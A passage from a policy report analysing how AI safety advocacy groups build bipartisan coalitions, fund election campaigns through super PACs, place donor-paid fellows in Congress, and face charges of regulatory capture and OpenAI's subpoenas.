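The clips do not contradict each other, and both audiences heard about jobs. Alliance for Secure AI's *Our Priorities* also gives everyone the same list of policies, including baseline standards for evaluating advanced models before and after release. The choice of Cruz is harder to defend, because that same month he was trying to stop states from regulating AI, an effort the Alliance opposed. The clip was real, but a Fox viewer could easily have taken him for an ally of the campaign.

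Separate organisations can avoid this problem if each speaks only for itself. Alliance for Better Future's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026) announced a conservative group that grew out of campaigns for children's safety online. Its policy council has members from nine organisations, including the Heritage Foundation, and it planned to spend at least $10 million in its first year. Its chairman says America cannot beat China by copying China's values. Brandon Guffey, a Republican legislator from South Carolina who lost his son to online sexual blackmail, spoke at its launch. The same arguments might persuade far fewer Republicans if they came from a safety researcher from San Francisco.

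### One duty in two versions

Suppose a group wants Congress to make AI developers report serious incidents. New York already has such a law. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places reporting duties on large developers and lets the state's attorney general seek civil penalties, according to Mondaq's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push*. For a federal bill, the group might write one version for legislators who care most about national security, which is how the Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents much of its own programme:

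> Foreign spies want America's most powerful AI. If they steal a model, or terrorists use one to plan an attack, the company must tell our security agencies within 72 hours.

It might write another for legislators who care most about consumer protection:

> When a car's brakes fail, the manufacturer has to report it. If a chatbot harms your child, the company should have to disclose it within 72 hours so that other families know.

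Each version sounds reasonable, but they describe different laws.

| | National-security version | Consumer-protection version |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of the most powerful models | Any company with a chatbot |
| What they report | Theft, or use in an attack | Harm to a user |
| Who reads the report | Security agencies | The public |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours |

Only the deadline matches. A senator who signed up for confidential reports on espionage would be surprised to find herself sponsoring a public register of chatbot injuries. The group could fix this by writing the duty first and putting the same paragraph into both versions:

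> Any company that trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power must report any theft of the model, any use of it in an attack, and any death or serious injury it helped to cause. Reports go to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. The department publishes them within 90 days, after removing details that would help an attacker.

The advocacy group can then add why theft matters to the security version and why injuries matter to the consumer version. Both versions describe the same duty, and the two sponsors disagree only about which part matters most. Some supporters may drop out when they see the full text. A security hawk may object to publication, and a consumer group may dislike the exemption for small developers. The advocacy group is better off learning of these objections before it introduces the bill than during a committee hearing.

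Adapting a message becomes deception when it leads two audiences to believe things about the bill that cannot both be true. A group can check for this by showing each audience the version written for the other. If either audience would then withdraw its support, the group has left out something that mattered.

Omissions are harder to judge when they concern a group's other aims. The Future of Life Institute's "Protect What's Human" campaign could spend up to $8 million and began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026). The campaign calls for "commonsense AI safety rules", and Combs (2026), in *'Protect what's human'*, describes it as part of an effort to curb the power of technology companies. The Institute has also petitioned for a ban on superintelligence,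 and it would mislead legislators if it counted voters as supporters of that ban merely because they liked the campaign's advertisements.

### Converts, traitors and coalitions

Leicht wrote his warning in 2025, when groups well suited to the Biden years were rushing to sound Republican. He mocks proposals that call a project "America First" just because it is in America. He argues that Republican officials can see what such groups are doing and stop treating them as neutral experts. Democrats remember who courted the other side, and a group busy with Republicans misses its chance to shape the Democrats' next platform. Leicht thinks the most likely outcome is that a group fails to move Republicans at all but looks right-wing enough for Democrats to reject it.

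He supports his claim about the loss of trust with reasoning rather than cases, but he does give an example of borrowed rhetoric backfiring. The Trump administration scrapped Biden's framework for controlling AI chip exports to allow large sales to the Middle East, and defended the decision by talking about winning the AI race. AI policy groups had been repeating that language for months, but the decision went against most of their advice.

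He accepts some adaptation. A group that has long worried about Chinese competition can say so to Republicans, and one that works on jobs can appeal to their concern for American workers. He thinks groups that want a treaty with China or close oversight of AI companies should either stay independent experts or take their case to the Democrats. This fits AE Studio's advice about genuine conservatives and is compatible with the co-sponsor rule. A group that has always worked with both parties has less need to reinvent itself after an election.

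Defenders of broad coalitions reply that every lasting coalition contains people with different motives. Ben Cumming, the Future of Life Institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that no other issue has Bannon, Sanders, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader fighting for the same thing. In *Campaigns in Emerging Issues*, Andrew Freedman, who founded the AI policy group Fathom, draws on his experience of cannabis regulation to argue for unlikely coalitions.

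Different motives matter more when a law is vague, because someone must later decide what it means. The Kids Online Safety Act, a bill with sponsors from both parties, would require online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to children. According to Spitfire News, its Republican co-sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, heavily implied that its real purpose was to keep children from becoming transgender by limiting what they could read about LGBTQ people. Few of the bill's supporters on the left would accept that as a harm to prevent, but officials who shared Blackburn's view might enforce the law as if it were one. Officials would have less room to read their own aims into an incident-reporting law that lists thefts, attacks and injuries.

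A coalition can also avoid telling people different things by having everyone sign one letter. In September 2026, more than two dozen groups from the left and right signed one asking the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). This was a very small request. Four months earlier, more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon and Steinhauser, had urged him to test and approve the most powerful models before their release (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The letter from a single side asked for much more, though two letters are thin evidence that broader coalitions ask for less.

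## The case for taking part in elections

A senator who ignores a letter or a briefing about AI usually loses nothing. In Hall and Deardorff's account, lobbyists help her do more of what she already wants, so if AI is tenth on her list of priorities, free research probably won't move it up. An election can change her priorities. She will find time for an issue that could lose her the seat, and she may drop a bill if sponsoring it would bring millions of dollars in attack advertisements.

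Some advocates conclude that persuasion fails without electoral power. The Public First network backs candidates of both parties who favour rules for AI companies. Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, have worked mostly against Republicans and try to make AI-industry money embarrassing for any candidate who benefits from it.

### The industry's head start

Leading the Future, the first big AI super PAC, launched in August 2025 with money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Fortune (2025), it hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a crypto sceptic, in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake built up an enormous fund, used it to punish candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules, and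 spent freely on allies and potential allies in both parties.

When a super PAC spends $10 million to defeat one legislator, it mainly affects others who are thinking of sponsoring similar bills, and it may not have to buy another advertisement to deter them. Leading the Future targeted Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Wimbish, writing in The American Prospect, thought the donors wanted to make an example of him.

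Leading the Future says it supports federal rules on AI, and Axios reported that in May 2026 it endorsed three Democrats who had all said that AI needs regulating. It wants a single federal law to override the states' laws, and it argues that heavy regulation protects incumbents and helps China. For the purposes of this report it is cross-party, as is Public First. The two groups disagree about how strict the rules should be and whether states may write their own.

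If nobody counters a network like this, it decides which positions on AI are dangerous for a politician to hold. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, responded in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) by promising that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". On this view, the other side has already brought election money into AI policy, so a safety group can only choose whether legislators see money on one side or on both.

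### Friends in both parties

Carson is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and his co-founder, Chris Stewart, is a former Republican congressman from Utah. Both had worked on AI policy before. Carson co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy non-profit, in late 2023 and became its president. The group describes itself as bipartisan on its page *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*. Stewart chaired the AI team at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Donald Trump. Their network has nearly the same structure as Leading the Future's.

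| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Lead super PAC | Leading the Future | Public First PAC |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| Issue advertising and policy | Build American AI | Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) |
| Largest known sources of money | Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, $100 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million, to the non-profit only |

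According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, Carson leads the Democratic super PAC and Stewart the Republican one. The arrangement lets each man raise money and buy advertisements without asking his own party's donors to help the other side. Leading the Future also has an arm for each party, and it transferred $10 million to each in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

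Five donors gave almost all of Leading the Future's roughly $126 million, according to federal filings up to late October set out in Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election*. Public First's money is harder to trace because Public First Action does not have to name its donors. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, was the only donor on record, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to the network. By the end of June Public First Action said it had raised $80 million in all.

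The offer is a kind of insurance for legislators. Suppose a Republican wants to co-sponsor a bill on compulsory testing but fears that a challenger with industry money will beat him in the next primary. A briefing can't protect him from that, but Defending Our Values can point to its record of advertising for others as evidence that he is likely to get help. If enough members of both parties expect such help, the rule that every bill needs co-sponsors from both sides becomes easier to satisfy.

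Bores's race is the main test so far of whether the insurance works. When spending on attacks against him had reached $1.1 million, Public First's Democratic arm responded with $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Public First eventually spent $15 million supporting him against Leading the Future's $8 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, but he lost. A nervous legislator could reasonably conclude either that help would come or that it might not be enough to win.

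Voters also learned nothing about AI from much of the advertising. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes one advertisement from the AI-funded super PACs that quoted Trump's praise for a Utah Republican, and another that credited an Oregon Democrat with standing up to drug companies. Such advertisements may well win a seat, and they can make the winner grateful or cautious because she knows who helped her and why. But they can't show her that her voters care about AI, since voters heard nothing about it from them.

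A network that supports allies in both parties can also end up supporting both candidates in one race. The New Republic's *What All the AI Spending in This Ohio District Race Is Really* reports that Jobs and Democracy PAC spent more than $512,000 on Brian Poindexter, a Democrat running for an Ohio seat in the House. In July, Public First Action included his Republican opponent, Max Miller, in a $15 million programme of support for Republicans. This is strong evidence that the network does not favour a party, but weaker evidence that it was spending to get a policy adopted, since either man would have found it hard to say what he could do to lose its support.

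### Making the money a liability

Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC launched in June 2026, tries to make the AI industry's wealth count against it with voters. Progressive organisers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix lead the group. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups in AI politics, lists employees of AI companies and two unions of teachers and professors among the group's backers. On its page *Who we are*, Guardrails Alliance promises to publish donor networks and name the politicians who benefit from them. Its first advertisements were a $250,000 pair of videos telling Manhattan voters how much AI billionaires wanted Bores to lose.

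The method does not require a group to match the industry's spending. If Leading the Future buys $1 million of advertisements for a candidate, her opponent can call her the AI billionaires' choice, and a much smaller sum may be enough to spread that phrase. Once the industry's help loses more votes than it wins, candidates will ask the industry to stay away. In October, Guardrails Alliance put $1.2 million into races against three candidates whom Leading the Future had backed (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*).

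Two of the three were Republicans, and the other was Jimmy Gomez, a sitting Democrat from California whose challenger was a democratic socialist. Guardrails Alliance will therefore attack a Democrat, at least from the left, and is not an arm of the Democratic Party. But according to Blavity, Thomas has spoken of stopping an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the tech sector, and few Republican legislators would want to be seen with a group that talks that way.

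Tomorrow Together is openly Democratic. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, founded it with Karthik Ganapathy, and all six of its targets in November were Republicans. Gage attributes the money behind this wing of AI politics to tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, but gives no breakdown for Tomorrow Together. After the election, the group announced a $1.1 million research project on how to talk to voters about AI. In Associated Press' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026), Flaherty says voters did not know which party to trust on AI when the campaign began, and that Trump's opposition to regulation has since given Democrats the lead.

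The best argument for the partisan route is historical. In 2010, Congress passed the Affordable Care Act, which extended health insurance to millions of Americans, without a single Republican vote, and the law survived a Republican attempt to repeal it in 2017. A proposal acceptable to both parties can wait for years because neither needs it. A party that has promised its voters something has a reason to spend scarce legislative time on it, and when the party lacks the votes for a law, its officials can keep pushing in agencies and state governments.

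Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that he expects Congress to deal with AI one way or another, and that the organised constituencies that turn up will shape the result. He thinks AI safety will never match the industry's money just by being a persuasive cause, and that it needs allies who already have some power, such as workers and parents.

Democrats could pass the main health bill without Republican votes because they and their allies held the 60 Senate seats they needed. A simple majority can pass a budget bill, but the Senate's rules largely confine such bills to taxes and spending, and a duty to test AI models would probably not qualify. A Republican president could also veto a Democratic bill. In Washington, the partisan route is mostly a plan for after the next presidential election, though it could produce laws sooner in states that one party controls.

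Shaming donors may get results faster than legislation. Curi reports that Brockman pulled a $25 million donation out of Leading the Future in the autumn of 2026 after pressure from tech workers, whom Guardrails Alliance had helped to rally. The election results are weaker evidence. All the candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together targeted in November lost, but most were Republicans in a year of large Democratic gains, and Gage herself warns that the campaigns' effect is hard to separate from that of the Democratic swing.

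This strategy is awkward for Public First. If voters come to despise AI-industry money, they may not distinguish Anthropic's from OpenAI's. Opponents could then use AI-company funding against Republicans backed by Defending Our Values as well as those backed by American Mission. Guardrails Alliance is also exposed because it takes donations from AI-company employees, though it can reply that workers who want rules for their employer are different from the employer.

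Industry donors also have to choose between funding one party and funding both. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* reports that Trump's allies resented the industry's gifts to Democrats, and that a new group, Innovation Council, planned to spend $100 million on Republicans alone. Giving to both parties can win donors allies in each, but it can also annoy leaders who expect loyalty.

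### Trust after an advertisement

Election spending can damage the work that safety groups do between elections. Suppose a Republican on the House science committee wins a race in which Jobs and Democracy PAC supported his opponent. Three months later, a researcher from a non-profit that Carson has led offers to brief the congressman's staff on model testing. The briefing may be accurate and balanced, but the staff still have to wonder whether their answers will affect the next round of advertisements, and the easiest way to avoid that risk is to decline the meeting.

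Companies take this risk all the time. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) criticizes corporations for spending on elections and then lobbying the winners, and there is little sign that winners refuse to see them. A legislator might return a safety group's calls faster once the group has a super PAC. But a company can also offer jobs and investment in the district, while a research group has little to offer except credible advice. The threat of election spending also gives the group no leverage over civil servants or standards committee members, who don't stand for election, so with them it may gain only the reputation that comes with such spending.

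Critics also suggest that Anthropic wants policies that would benefit itself, according to Citation Needed. Campaign Legal Center describes donations from Anthropic and from OpenAI's leaders as the AI industry's attempt to buy influence. Anthropic (2026) had already argued, when it announced its first donation, that good rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. It also argued that transparency duties should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, which would spare small competitors.

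The reply deals with start-ups better than with rivals of Anthropic's own size. A law requiring tests that Anthropic already runs would cost Anthropic little and a competitor that skipped them a great deal. The law could still be good, since perhaps the competitor should have been running the tests. Some of what Anthropic asks for would also bind Anthropic. In July it said governments should ultimately be able to block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. A legislator can judge each clause by what it would do, whoever paid for the campaign. But OpenAI's allies can now answer any clause by pointing to who paid, and a busy legislator may accept that answer without reading the clause.

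### What separate organisations can and cannot do

The Los Angeles Times reports that the AI companies have stressed their independence from the political groups. Anthropic also restricted both its gifts to public education and policy work, so neither may fund efforts to influence a candidate's election. Anthropic called Public First Action "bipartisan" in February and "nonpartisan" in the July announcement. "Bipartisan" better fits a group tied to super PACs.

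Such restrictions stop a donor's money from paying directly for a campaign advertisement, but the gift can still free other donors' money to pay for one. Suppose a 501(c)(4) has $50 million from other donors and plans to spend $40 million on public education and $10 million on elections. A company then gives it $20 million for education only.

| | Before the gift | After the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Education, from the company | $0 | $20 million |
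| Education, from other donors | $40 million | $20 million |
| Elections, from other donors | $10 million | $30 million |

The group complies fully with the restriction and still triples its election spending. If it had raised its education budget to $60 million, the gift would have had only the effect the company described. An outsider can distinguish the two cases only by knowing what the group would have spent on education without the gift.

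Education can affect an election too. Build American AI spent at least $2.5 million on television advertisements in Ohio that praised data centres in the weeks before a Senate election in which data centres were a leading issue. It endorsed neither candidate and described the advertisements in its filings as "non-candidate issue ads". Public First Action could use Anthropic's money to run similar advertisements for the other side and stay within Anthropic's terms, provided that the advertisements left out candidates and that their purpose really was education.

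Separate accounts do even less to keep organisations apart when the same people run them. American law lets one person lead both a non-profit that advises legislators and a super PAC that campaigns against some of them. That person does not need to threaten the legislators, because they can see the connection in the filings. Outsiders also blur the legal distinction between the two kinds of organisation. The New Republic's article on the Ohio race calls Public First Action a PAC in one sentence and a non-profit in the next.

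A safety group that wants to influence elections and still be heard as an expert could go further than the law requires by giving its research body a separate director and board, refusing research grants from anyone who funds its super PAC, and publishing the donors to both. Public First Action still keeps most of its donor list private, so a congressman who lost support because of its advertisements cannot find out whether the people who paid for them also pay for the next briefing he is offered.

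## The case that these groups are not neutral

Critics were asking who pays for advice on AI almost two years before the first big AI super PAC launched. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The critics' objection, which was unrelated to elections, was that one donor had so many people in the offices that would write the rules.

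Other critics say that safety rules protect the leading AI companies from competitors, or that a focus on catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is already harming. All of these criticisms could be true of a group that treats both parties fairly.

### Donor-paid staff in Congress

The specialists were fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that trains people with technical skills and pays for them to spend a year or two in a government office or think tank. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises Politico's findings. Senator Chuck Schumer was leading Congress's work on AI, and his three main allies, one Democrat and two Republicans, each had a fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security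 and for two committees involved in AI rules. The arrangement is legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay such salaries.

Politico inferred from these facts that the fellows were closely tied to a network pushing Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks, and it reported critics' fear that this would divert Congress from rules that would restrain technology companies sooner. Many of its sources called the arrangement a conflict of interest. But Lazzaro's account names no bill or clause that a fellow changed. A salary shows only that a donor had an opportunity to influence an office. A reporter would need something like drafts of a bill from before and after the fellow arrived to show that the donor used it.

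A later Washington Examiner article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, came closer to linking the fellows to a specific policy. Many effective altruists favour limits on the export of advanced chips to China, and according to Horizon's profile of one fellow, she spent her time at the House Foreign Affairs Committee "supporting export controls". Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had a fellow in his office, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to shape it. Many national security hawks want the same controls, so Banks might well have introduced the bill without the fellow.

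Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, responded in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Open Philanthropy had incubated the fellowship and given it almost $3 million, but he said he had run it independently from the start. Horizon takes no policy positions, and fellows and offices choose each other and decide what to work on. He said Horizon refuses money from donors who want to influence particular policies. On fellows from AI companies, he said some former employees are quite critical of what they saw there.

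The placements support his claim about party balance. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It also noted that some fellows had published essays attacking the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

Even if Horizon's answer is entirely true, the donor can still have the kind of influence that Hall and Deardorff describe. Most of Horizon's fellows have backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, so a donor who pays for them increases the hours that Congress spends on those subjects, whether or not any fellow repeats the donor's views.

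The money is also fairly concentrated. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million, or 39 per cent of the total. Another $6.5 million came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on gifts from wealthy individuals, so the filings don't show whose money it was. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, so anyone tracing such grants now has to search under both names. Coefficient Giving (2025) says the new name reflects its work with several donors rather than mainly Good Ventures, and that it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014.

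Some people inside the field share the critics' unease. Ngo (2024), who worked at OpenAI at the time, wrote in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and prefers to hire people who share its worries. Outsiders can't inspect motives, so they judge the community by its effect on the balance of power and push back. Ngo recommended doing more to inform the public and less to put sympathetic people in charge.

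The sums are small compared with corporate lobbying. At the base salary of $105,000 that Zwetsloot gave, fifteen congressional fellows would cost about $1.6 million a year. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that Google spent $16.5 million on lobbying in 2025 and Meta spent $26 million. But fellows work inside congressional offices, so they don't have to ask for a meeting as lobbyists do.

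Congress could end the argument by hiring its own experts. Until the 1990s it had an Office of Technology Assessment, which submitted its reports for approval to a party-balanced board of a dozen legislators. The office cost $22 million a year when Congress closed it, and one advocate of a replacement estimates it would cost closer to $100 million today. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that privately funded fellowships are broadly positive, but he wonders why Congress doesn't hire such people itself. Zwetsloot also says that government needs its own permanent expertise. Without it, an office that turned away donor-paid fellows would probably rely more on briefings from AI companies.

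### Who gains from safety rules

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that a company bends regulation to its own benefit. In Sacks's account, Anthropic frightens officials into passing strict rules that only it can easily comply with, which pushes start-ups and freely available models out of the market. He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy".

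Sacks named Anthropic, but his charge also applies to the safety groups, since they campaign for many of the same laws. If he is right, they serve the company's interests whether or not they take its money.

Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a rebuttal and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company. When Sacks repeated the charge the following summer, Amodei gave a more specific answer, saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies, itself included, and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has backed exempt companies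 with low revenue or low spending on training.

Knowing who pays to comply with a law and which companies supported or opposed it would help settle this. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is a convenient test because Anthropic endorsed it.

The law's heaviest duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and explain how they applied it to each new model. Developers that pass only the computing threshold have lighter duties, which include reporting serious incidents to the state. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model has none of these duties.

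Among the companies that do pay to comply, larger ones still have an advantage. Compliance costs of $2 million a year would take 0.33 per cent of revenue at a developer that brings in $600 million, but 0.003 per cent at Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year by the summer of 2026. The smaller company's share is over a hundred times larger, but it is still unlikely to drive the company out of business. SB 53 would need to cost far more to protect larger developers from competition.

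The companies' positions don't fit the charge well either. If the law sheltered the leading developers as a group, they should have welcomed it, but OpenAI asked for changes. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, says it never opposed the bill and only submitted "comments for harmonization with other standards", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. A company that asks a state to bring its rules into line with other standards seems to see those rules as a burden. A year earlier, OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the stricter SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

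Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is weak evidence of its motives, because a company that wanted to hurt its rivals and one that sincerely wanted safety rules would both have endorsed it. The law could still give Anthropic an advantage over OpenAI, but only if compliance cost OpenAI more, and both companies had already published safety plans of the kind the law requires.

Sacks has a better argument against licensing. In August 2026 he warned that a "DMV for AI", named after the American offices that license drivers, would delay models while they awaited approval and put the United States at a disadvantage against China. SB 53 creates no such delay, but Anthropic's July proposal to let governments block dangerous releases might. A three-month wait would annoy a company that already sells several models, but it could put a start-up that has raised enough money to train one out of business.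 Amodei's exemptions would protect start-ups that stay behind the leading companies, but not one that is trying to catch up with them.

Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, accepts that large restaurant chains can probably follow food-safety rules more easily than small restaurants can. But San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and he thinks the public is plainly better off with the rules. The comparison is weaker for AI because training a leading model already costs far more than opening a restaurant, so few companies can compete even without regulation. Sacks also has an interest, because venture capitalists make money from start-ups that a licensing system might delay.

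### Which harms count

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. The letter angered researchers who study discrimination, labour and rights. They said it drew attention to speculative dangers and away from harm the industry was already doing.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) collect the arguments on both sides in *Views on AI aren't binary*. Critics of the focus on catastrophe argue that the people who lose jobs or loans because of biased systems often belong to minorities, while a catastrophe would harm everyone. They suspect that this is why catastrophe preoccupies the well educated and well off, who are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first". In their view, treating catastrophe as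 the main problem is a political choice, even if the people who make it describe it as impartial concern for humanity.

Critics also say that the AI safety community has drawn money, students and officials' attention away from present harms, and that it has been better at getting sympathetic people into influential posts. European rights groups raised a related objection in a letter about the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. The word "safety" is also contested, because if it covers only extinction risk, a biased system that leads police to the wrong person is not a safety problem.

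Researchers who worry about catastrophe reply that their critics dismiss the danger without showing that it isn't real. They say AI is improving unpredictably and nobody knows how to ensure that a powerful system's goals are compatible with people's. If they are right, fixing biased software while ignoring this problem would do little good. Some also deny that their side gets more of the funding.

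Bristow and colleagues call the division a false binary, though they find real disagreements. The first group thinks an uncontrollable AI is extremely unlikely in the foreseeable future, while the second expects that people will eventually be able to build one. The groups also tend to hold different values. The first gives priority to people who already bear the heaviest burdens, and the second tries to protect the greatest number, including future generations. But many researchers fit neither description, and both groups think technology companies rarely take responsibility seriously and support many of the same regulations. Some advocates go further and argue that both kinds of harm have one source, the unaccountable power of a few AI companies, so the two groups should fight it together.

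The paper argues convincingly that one group's success need not come at the other's expense. A law that makes companies report deaths, injuries and stolen models would help people on both sides. But someone still has to decide what a law covers. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A hiring tool that unfairly rejected thousands of applicants would fall well outside that definition. A group that spent a year working on SB 53 could have spent that year working on hiring tools instead.

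Leaving discrimination out of a bill may also make Republican co-sponsors easier to find. If so, some groups win support from both parties partly by choosing which victims to talk about. A list of co-sponsors doesn't justify that choice, but the groups can defend it by saying openly that they think catastrophe is likely enough, or bad enough, to come first.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while California's legislature was still considering SB 53, OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode, a youth advocacy group that supported the bill, and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally, according to Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or testify. Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit* reports that at least seven non-profits received them, including the San Francisco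 Foundation and The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies.

OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its legal fight with Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a rival company and had challenged OpenAI's plan to restructure. It demanded information about the groups' donors and all communications that mentioned Musk, Meta or its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, says OpenAI also wanted everything his group had said to journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups.

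Kwon called this routine fact-finding. He said Encode had sided with Musk early in the case, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether critics who had recently become active were co-ordinating with Musk and who was funding them. He denied that the company was suing Encode or Calvin, and said it is normal for a sheriff to deliver such papers.

Calvin accused OpenAI of legal intimidation. Six of the seven groups had no part in the lawsuit, and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief and denied any contact with Musk. Encode, The Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation deny that he funded them. Johnston said that if OpenAI had simply asked about Musk's money, he would have answered "man I wish". Groups reported that insurers had refused to cover them. Some OpenAI employees publicly criticised the subpoenas. In *OpenAI #15*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the conspiracy theory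 was probably a pretext, and that it would be even worse if OpenAI believed it.

OpenAI was entitled to wonder who pays its critics, since others ask the same about Horizon. Messages can also reveal co-ordination that bank records don't. But OpenAI didn't need every conversation a small non-profit has had with lawmakers, most of which would concern legislation, to look for Musk's influence. Even if Kwon's explanation is sincere, other groups have learned that they may face a legal bill and lose their insurance if they criticise OpenAI. Their donors also have a new reason to stay anonymous, which will make it harder to check who funds the field.

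### A test of independence

A reader who wants to judge a group without access to its private records can ask four questions. They work equally well for a safety group, a trade association or a think tank that attacks both.

| Question | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name its funders? | Names and amounts for all large donors, including those who give through another foundation | A promise to take no company money |
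| Does it disclose its meetings? | A list of officials, dates and subjects | A statement that it talks to all sides |
| Has it acted against a funder's interest? | Public support for a bill that the funder opposed, before the vote | Mild criticism after the vote |
| Does it criticise either party? | The same objection to the same conduct by Republicans and Democrats | One old complaint about each |

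In the United States, federal lobbying reports name the chambers and agencies that a group contacted but not the individual officials, so the group has to publish most of the second answer voluntarily. A good answer to the third question is the least likely to be accidental, because a group that opposes its funder risks losing the grant. Public First, whose largest known donor is Anthropic, could give one by backing a bill that Anthropic opposed.

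Simply counting a group's complaints about each party would mislead, since the party in power does more that a safety group might object to. Comparing the group's responses to similar events is a better test. If it criticized Trump, a Republican, for revoking Biden's order on AI, it should also have commented when Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047.

Horizon does fairly well on the first question, apart from the money that reached it through intermediaries. The third and fourth questions don't apply because it takes no positions. A reader could look instead at what its fellows write once they are in their jobs, and whether Good Ventures would dislike any of it.

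## Do safety groups change European standards and codes?

A group can pass all four of those tests and still have no effect on the rules. The European Union is a good place to look for an effect because the AI Act, its 2024 law on AI, leaves much of the detail to documents that outside experts help to write. These include harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, including the most advanced ones, which worry safety groups most.

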